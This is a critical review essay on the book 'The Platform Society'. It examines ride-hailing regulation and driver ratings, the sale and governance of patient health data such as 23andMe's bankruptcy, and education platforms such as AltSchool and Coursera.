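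Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ten-mile ride costs 40 reais anywhere in the city and the company takes a quarter of it, 10 reais. A credit costs 0.60 reais a mile in the centre and 0.10 reais a mile in a poorly served district on the outskirts. The company then pays the city 6 reais for the central ride and keeps 4. For the ride on the outskirts, it pays 1 real and keeps 9. Because it earns more than twice as much on the outskirts, it might offer drivers a bonus to work there.

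*The Platform Society* presents the scheme as a law under review, but São Paulo had already put a version of it into force. In May 2016 the mayor, Fernando Haddad, legalized ride-hailing by decree and required the companies to buy credits at a base price of 0.10 reais a kilometre. The credits for a ten-kilometre ride therefore cost one real, and a discount could save the company at most that much, which is far too little to draw cars away from the centre, where passengers are easier to find. São Paulo showed that a city can charge platforms for using its roads, but using the price to influence where they operate would require a higher charge.

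Helsinki ran its own service, Kutsuplus, which let passengers book a seat in a van through an app and used software to combine their trips into a shared route. The city cancelled it because each trip needed a subsidy of 17 euros. Van Dijck and colleagues object that the number of rides had grown by 59 per cent in 2015 and that the subsidies were falling. They also point out that Uber lost more than $1 billion in the first half of 2016 and could still carry on. It is fair to complain that Uber got time to grow and Kutsuplus did not, although taxpayers, unlike Uber's investors, had no prospect of a return on their money.

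Judging whether Kutsuplus was good for Helsinki takes more than its subsidy and number of rides. In *An assessment framework for safeguarding public values on mobility platforms*, Riemens, Nast and colleagues (2021) developed a way to judge such services by their effects on the people concerned and by how much democratic control those people have. They tried it on Kutsuplus and two other pilots, UbiGo and Whim. Chapter 4 calls for this sort of practical procedure but doesn't supply one.

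### Ratings in place of licences

Supporters of ride-hailing argued that it needed less regulation because passengers could regulate drivers themselves. A taxi authority checks drivers before they start work, while Uber's passengers rate them from one to five stars after every ride, which supposedly removes bad drivers.

*The Platform Society* shows on page 91 that Uber's ratings hardly help passengers choose a driver. Passengers see a driver's average only after the driver has accepted the ride, and they cannot compare drivers. Uber, however, uses the ratings to manage its workforce. It sends drivers their weekly averages and advice on how to behave, and it generally removed those who fell below about 4.65, though the threshold varied. A driver who gets five stars from 64 passengers and four stars from 36 averages 4.64, just below that level, even though most of the 36 probably thought they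 were giving a good mark.

Ratings are also a poor guide to safety. A passenger cannot tell whether the brakes would hold in an emergency, which is why cities inspect taxis. Ratings do not cover the traffic a ride adds or the neighbourhoods a driver never visits. They can even make rides more dangerous. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in which drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

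Van Dijck and colleagues complained that drivers had no independent body to appeal to. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority found that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. EU privacy law restricts fully automated decisions of this kind.

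Uber plans to appeal. Euronext reported that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies in question years ago (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The fine came four years after the period it covers, so even if it stands, it will do little for a driver who lost a month's income in 2019.

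Automated decisions are often wrong, too. Nearly a third of the platform workers whom Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

### Entrepreneurs or employees

The business scholar Arun Sundararajan gives the most favourable account of this kind of work. A company used to be the cheapest way to organize many people, because finding customers, handling payments and establishing trust were expensive for someone working alone. A platform does all three cheaply, so the driver can become a "micro-entrepreneur" who decides when to work and has no boss, and customers get more and better services.

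Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal accept that drivers choose their hours (p. 84), but dispute that they are otherwise independent entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs normally set their own prices, whereas Uber sets prices for its drivers. Uber also uses its software to influence their hours, the one thing they do control. A driver who tries to log off may get a message saying that another $10 would bring the day's earnings to $330. Uber found that drivers took more notice of texts about when and where to work if they seemed to come from a fictional woman called Laura. Drivers can ignore these messages, but the company sending them controls the market and holds their ratings.

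Drivers bear an entrepreneur's risks. No employer pays toward their pensions or disability insurance, so part of the cost of old age and illness falls on them or on the state. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal conclude on page 94 that drivers are neither employees nor entrepreneurs in the traditional sense. They suggest that cities could demand decent pay for drivers in return for the use of their streets, or that governments could create new kinds of taxation and social insurance for such workers.

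Miconi complained that the book gives "very little attention" to labour and to the conflict between labour and capital, a criticism that Gelderblom (2019) had already made in another review. The complaint about labour is unfair to chapter 4, which devotes a section to it and returns to it when discussing ratings and cooperatives, but the complaint about conflict is right. The chapter mainly describes what Uber does to drivers, and it mentions the lawsuits in which they demanded to be treated as employees only in an endnote. It also never works out what a driver earns after paying for the car and petrol, which a reader would need to know to decide between Sundararajan and the critics.

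### Drivers in court and in law

Drivers went on to win important rulings in those lawsuits. In March 2020 France's highest civil court ruled that a former Uber driver had been an employee, because he could not build up his own clientele or set his fares. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed that entitles them to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The British judges relied on much the same evidence as van Dijck and colleagues, including Uber's control of fares and its use of ratings.

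In California, by contrast, drivers remain contractors, with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Voters approved this arrangement through Proposition 22 in November 2020, after Uber and other companies had spent heavily on the campaign, and the state's supreme court upheld the measure in 2024.

The European Union tried to settle the matter for all platforms with its 2024 Platform Work Directive. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Authorities can invoke the presumption on their own initiative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, so a driver does not have to sue first. Workers gain the right to know how automated systems evaluate them and to contest the results, and only a human may suspend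 or dismiss a worker. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed.

A directive has little effect until each member state writes it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that 23 of the 27 had missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before as countries that had implemented the directive. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. France was still drafting its law, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments intend to use the new legislation to weaken existing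 labour laws.

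## Health and education: patient data, school software and online courses

Health and education are the two mostly public sectors the book covers. In both, van Dijck, Poell and de Waal worry most that companies will gain control of something the public has paid for and helped to make.

Chapter 5 (pp. 97–116) begins with the Royal Free, a British public hospital that gave DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company, access to the records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind wanted to build Streams, an app that would alert staff to kidney disease. The hospital had no separate data on kidney patients, so it shared five years of everyone's records, including abortions, drug overdoses and HIV status. In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law. (The book attributes the ruling to the National Data Guardian, a different watchdog, who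 had objected earlier that year.)

Most critics of the DeepMind deal worried about privacy. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal also worried about who would own the resulting knowledge. DeepMind got the data free and charged only a nominal fee for its software, but the fee would probably rise after five years, and by then no competitor would have learned as much from comparable records. Better privacy protection would not have solved this problem, because a company can keep patients' records secure and still be the only one able to study them. Giving every researcher a copy, however, would create more places from which the records could leak.

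### Three ways to collect health data

Health platforms tell users that sharing data will help both them and medicine. Chapter 5 compares three that make versions of this promise. 23andMe sells DNA tests, PatientsLikeMe is a site where people with the same illness share their experiences, and mPower is an iPhone app for studying Parkinson's disease.

| | 23andMe | PatientsLikeMe | mPower |
|---|---|---|---|
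| What users give | Saliva, $99 to $199, and answers to online questionnaires | Reports of symptoms, medicines, moods and side effects | Phone measurements of tremor, balance, gait and memory, plus survey answers |
| What they get | A report on ancestry and disease risks | Charts to show a doctor, and contact with other patients | A dashboard of their own symptoms |
| Who controls the data | A company that sells access to them | A company that sells anonymized data | Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit that promises not to sell contact details |
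| Who may study them | Researchers and drug firms the company chooses | More than eighty partners, including drug firms | Sage's team and, if the participant agrees, other qualified researchers |

More than 80 per cent of 23andMe's customers agreed to take part in research, which the company presented as a gift to science. In May 2012 it obtained a patent on genetic variants linked to Parkinson's disease, and some customers felt tricked. The Platform Society says on page 103 that the drug company Genentech paid $60 million in 2015 for 3,000 DNA profiles of Parkinson's patients, or $20,000 each, but Genentech paid only $10 million up front and the rest depended on results. The book was right, though, about where the business was heading. In July 2018 another drug company, GSK, invested $300 million in 23andMe and became its exclusive partner in finding targets for new drugs.

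The chapter also misdescribes 23andMe's dispute with the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. It says the agency banned the test in 2013 because the results were inaccurate (p. 102). In fact, the agency objected that 23andMe had not shown the results to be accurate.

PatientsLikeMe was more candid. It listed its partners and warned members that insurers or employers might use their data against them. Its members also produced useful research. After Italian scientists suggested that lithium slows ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, about 160 members with ALS took the drug and recorded their symptoms. Within nine months, their data contradicted the claim, and three conventional trials later reached the same conclusion.

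Critics objected that these patients had selected themselves and knew what they were taking. The researchers compared them with similar members who took no lithium, but did not assign the treatment at random. Still, patients who hope that a drug works tend to report improvement, so these patients' reports of no improvement are fairly convincing, while a positive result from the same method would be much harder to trust.

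mPower's researchers hoped for 20,000 participants, when most clinical trials have at most 500. The philosopher Tamar Sharon, whom the chapter cites, points out that iPhone owners are younger, richer and better educated than most people, while Parkinson's mainly affects the old. Many participants also lose interest quickly. Abhishek Pratap and colleagues later examined eight phone-based health studies, including mPower, and found that half the participants had stopped within about five and a half days.

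Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal complain on page 110 that mPower's website did not explain who could use the data. But Sage had asked participants whether to share their data only with its own team or with qualified researchers everywhere. In March 2016 it released the data of about 9,500 people who had chosen the wider option. So two years before the book came out, mPower was doing much of what the chapter says health platforms should do.

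### Transparency is not enough

Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal argue on page 112 that even complete transparency would leave universities and hospitals at a disadvantage. If Google explained exactly what it does with health data, a hospital would still lack the money and tools to do the same, and it could not combine medical records with people's searches or purchases. The authors therefore want governments to keep health data open to independent researchers.

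Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal note that "open" means different things in America and Europe. The American Health Data Initiative publishes government data and encourages companies to develop patentable products from them. The European Open Science Cloud is meant to help public researchers find, combine and reuse each other's data. The chapter also describes MiData, a Swiss cooperative whose members upload their own medical and fitness data. MiData avoids commercial data brokers but depends on other companies' phones and software.

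DeepMind set up an independent panel to review its health work, and *The Platform Society* presents the arrangement as a good example of how Europeans were balancing public and private interests (p. 115). In November 2018 Google took over the team behind DeepMind's Streams app, and the panel was disbanded. In 2021 Google announced that it would discontinue the app.

### Who bought the patients' data

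23andMe, once valued at $6 billion (Fortune, 2025), filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Hackers had obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri wrote in its ruling in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* that the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances. After the filing, 1.9 million customers, about one in eight, deleted their accounts.

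The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the company, then outbid it with $305 million. That price covered the whole business and came to about $23 for each of the 13 million remaining customers, less than a quarter of the price of the cheapest test. The database was evidently worth much less than the talk of a "gold mine" in chapter 5 suggests.

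California and four other states argued that their laws required 23andMe to get each customer's express consent before transferring genetic data. Neil Richards, the privacy ombudsman, recommended asking for consent even if the law did not require it. Judge Walsh approved the sale without requiring consent. 23andMe would first move the data to a new subsidiary, which TTAM would then buy. Walsh reasoned that the state laws could not have been meant to stop a company from moving data to its own subsidiary. He also pointed out that 23andMe could reach the same result through a bankruptcy plan, which would not need consent but would cost about $20 million more and give customers less privacy protection.

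*The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), a post on the bankruptcy-law blog Credit Slips, identifies a gap in this reasoning. The word "transfer" in these laws must have some limits, but that does not prove that this transfer falls outside them. California's lawyer was blunter, saying, "It has always been a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal, 2025). California dropped its appeal in August 2025.

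Since 2007, 23andMe had warned in its privacy statement that it might sell personal data along with the business. Customers had to tick a box saying they had read the statement, but could do so without opening it. They could delete their data or withdraw from research, but they had no say in who would own the database. The case supports the chapter's argument that privacy rules, even when a company follows them, do not determine who controls the data.

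The buyer, now the 23andMe Research Institute, promised to keep the old privacy policy and not to share personal data with insurers. It is a nonprofit, but that does not oblige it to open its database. In September 2025 it offered qualified researchers free access to data from a study with just over 1,200 participants, a tiny fraction of its customers (23andMe Research Institute, *Lung Cancer Genetics Study Launches Open-Source Data Platform to Research Community*, 2025). All of Us, an American government programme, is a public alternative. It released data on 747,000 people in July 2026, though *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its funding was being cut at the same time.

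Victims of the 2023 breach will share $46.75 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026). Divided among everyone affected, that would be less than $7 each.

In 2019 the American government, citing national security, made PatientsLikeMe's Chinese investor, iCarbonX, give up its stake, and UnitedHealth Group bought the company. UnitedHealth owns the largest health insurer in the United States, and PatientsLikeMe had warned its members about insurers. Members who had trusted the old owner with their data now had to trust an insurer's parent company, though the sale does not mean that UnitedHealth used the data to set premiums.

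The European Union's Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, addresses the chapter's main complaint. It will require hospitals and many companies to make health data available for research. Researchers will apply to a public body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure system, from which they can take only anonymous results. Both universities and companies can apply, but nobody may use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. Most of the research rules apply from 2029, and those for genetic data from 2031.

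Under this system, a company can still hold a database but no longer decides alone who may study it. Patients give up some control in return, because their data will be available unless they opt out, whereas 23andMe asked customers before using their data for research.

### Bildung and the measured pupil

In education, van Dijck, Poell and de Waal worry about what happens to teaching as well as to data. Chapter 6 (pp. 117–136) starts from *Bildung*, a German term for the formation of the whole person, which they use for the ideal of educating knowledgeable citizens as well as skilled workers. They add equality as a second ideal, because public schools are supposed to give every child an affordable education.

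Personalized school software breaks learning into exercises and quizzes, measures how a pupil does and chooses the next task. Critics call this "learnification". They argue that education takes years and much of it happens between people, so a series of well-chosen exercises is not enough. Software that infers a child's interests from past behaviour may also hide subjects the child would have come to like. But a teacher with thirty pupils can't always tell who is stuck, and data can help.

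Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal accept that teachers can use such data well. Their objection, a reasonable one in 2018, is that nobody had shown lasting benefits for most pupils. But they don't have evidence that personalized software damages *Bildung* either, and they never explain in the chapter how one might recognize such damage.

### AltSchool's playlists

Max Ventilla, formerly Google's head of personalization, founded AltSchool in California in 2013. By 2017 it ran six one-classroom schools, supported by more than a hundred technicians and data scientists. Every child had a tablet or laptop that recorded their work, and got a weekly "playlist" of activities. According to InsideHook's *Tech Billionaires Wasted Millions on Failed Education Startup AltSchool*, cameras on the walls also recorded lessons for teachers to review.

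AltSchool planned to test its software in its own schools, then sell it to people starting new schools, and finally to public schools. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal fear that a company with such detailed records of pupils might one day sell them to employers, who could look up how a job applicant had behaved in kindergarten (p. 125). The book gives no example of this happening.

The chapter claims that predictive software replaced teachers' judgement at AltSchool (p. 124), but by its own description teachers still made many of the decisions. They kept "cards" on each child's academic, social and emotional progress and used them to write the weekly plans. The company's engineers decided what the software would measure, and the software influenced what teachers noticed.

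AltSchool never grew as large as its investors hoped or its critics feared. In 2019 it became Altitude Learning, a software and training company, and handed its four remaining schools to Higher Ground Education, a Montessori operator, as EdSurge reported in *AltSchool Gets an Alt-Name and New Leadership* (2019). The company, which had raised $174 million, later sold its software too and shrank to a consultancy, according to EdSurge's *The Edtech Company Formerly Known as AltSchool Sold Its Tech* (2021). Higher Ground filed for bankruptcy in 2025. It had reported more than 150 schools the previous autumn but owned and operated only seven when it filed, according to the bankruptcy site ElevenFlo.

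### Coursera and the price of free courses

Coursera, which grew out of Stanford University in 2012, offers massive open online courses. Students can watch lectures and do exercises for free, and pay for extras such as certificates and supervised exams. The universities pay for most of the teaching material and the lecturers' time, and share any fees with Coursera. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal compare Coursera's model with the unbundling of newspapers. A university degree combines courses with tutoring, libraries and examinations, while Coursera sells the course or the certificate separately.

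Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal expect three public values to suffer: equal access, teachers' autonomy and public control of standards. Their evidence on autonomy comes from edX, a nonprofit rival, where the researcher Shreeharsh Kelkar watched instructors and universities gradually lose influence over the software. The designers wanted one system that would work everywhere, which left less room for teachers who wanted something different.

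The chapter is less reliable on how Coursera would make money. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal suggest on page 128 that trading user data was probably the most profitable option, but admit that nobody knew what Coursera was doing with the data. Coursera became a listed company in 2021 and had revenue of $695 million in 2024, mainly from individual learners and from employers and other institutions that bought training. It also has not replaced existing accreditation, though they feared it might. The American Council on Education, an established association of universities, has recommended that colleges give credit for some of the certificates Coursera sells.

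Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal's doubts about access have held up better. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente studied the courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX from 2012 to 2018. In the final year, only about 3 per cent of participants completed a course. This figure makes the courses look worse than they were, because many people sign up just to have a look, and about half of those who registered never opened the course. Among students who paid for a verified certificate, 46 per cent finished, but they were probably more motivated to begin with, so the fee may have made little difference. Growth in participation came almost entirely from the world's richest countries, which is more worrying for the promise of education for everyone.

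Paying for more support does not guarantee that people finish, either. New America's *OPM Watch* describes a British inspection that found few students were completing online bootcamps run by 2U, an American education company.

### Blended learning, open software and Dutch schools

Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal discuss two alternatives: blended learning, which combines online material with classroom teaching, and open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Blended learning leaves more decisions to local teachers. In a 2013 review of earlier studies, Barbara Means and colleagues found that students in blended courses did somewhat better than those taught only in classrooms. But the blended courses often included extra material or more time, which may explain the difference.

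Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal are cautious about their own proposal on open resources. They cite a study of two Australian schools in which open data proved expensive and did not make teachers and pupils more engaged. On page 134 they warn that "open" does not mean public or free, and that money for such projects could come out of the teaching budget.

The later history of edX supports this warning. In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold its courses and user base to 2U, a for-profit company, for $800 million, and 2U went bankrupt in 2024. The software remained open source, and a nonprofit backed by the two universities still maintains it, but this did not keep the course service nonprofit.

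Van Dijck later turned from ambitious start-ups to the software that ordinary schools use. In *The platformization of primary education in The Netherlands* (2021), Niels Kerssens and van Dijck examine how school software products work together. If suppliers follow common standards, a school can combine their products and replace one without losing the others, but if a company closely connects its own products, each one a school adds makes that company harder to leave. In *Governed by Edtech?* (2022), they treat a school's freedom to decide how it teaches as a public value that needs protection. Their approach is better than chapter 6's focus on AltSchool because a school can lose control gradually through a series of convenient purchases.

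Dutch schools have had some success in bargaining together. In 2021 the country's data protection authority advised them to stop using Google's education software unless Google dealt with serious privacy risks. SIVON, a cooperative of school boards, and SURF, its counterpart for universities, negotiated with Google. Google agreed to restrict its use of pupils' and students' data, and the schools kept using the software.
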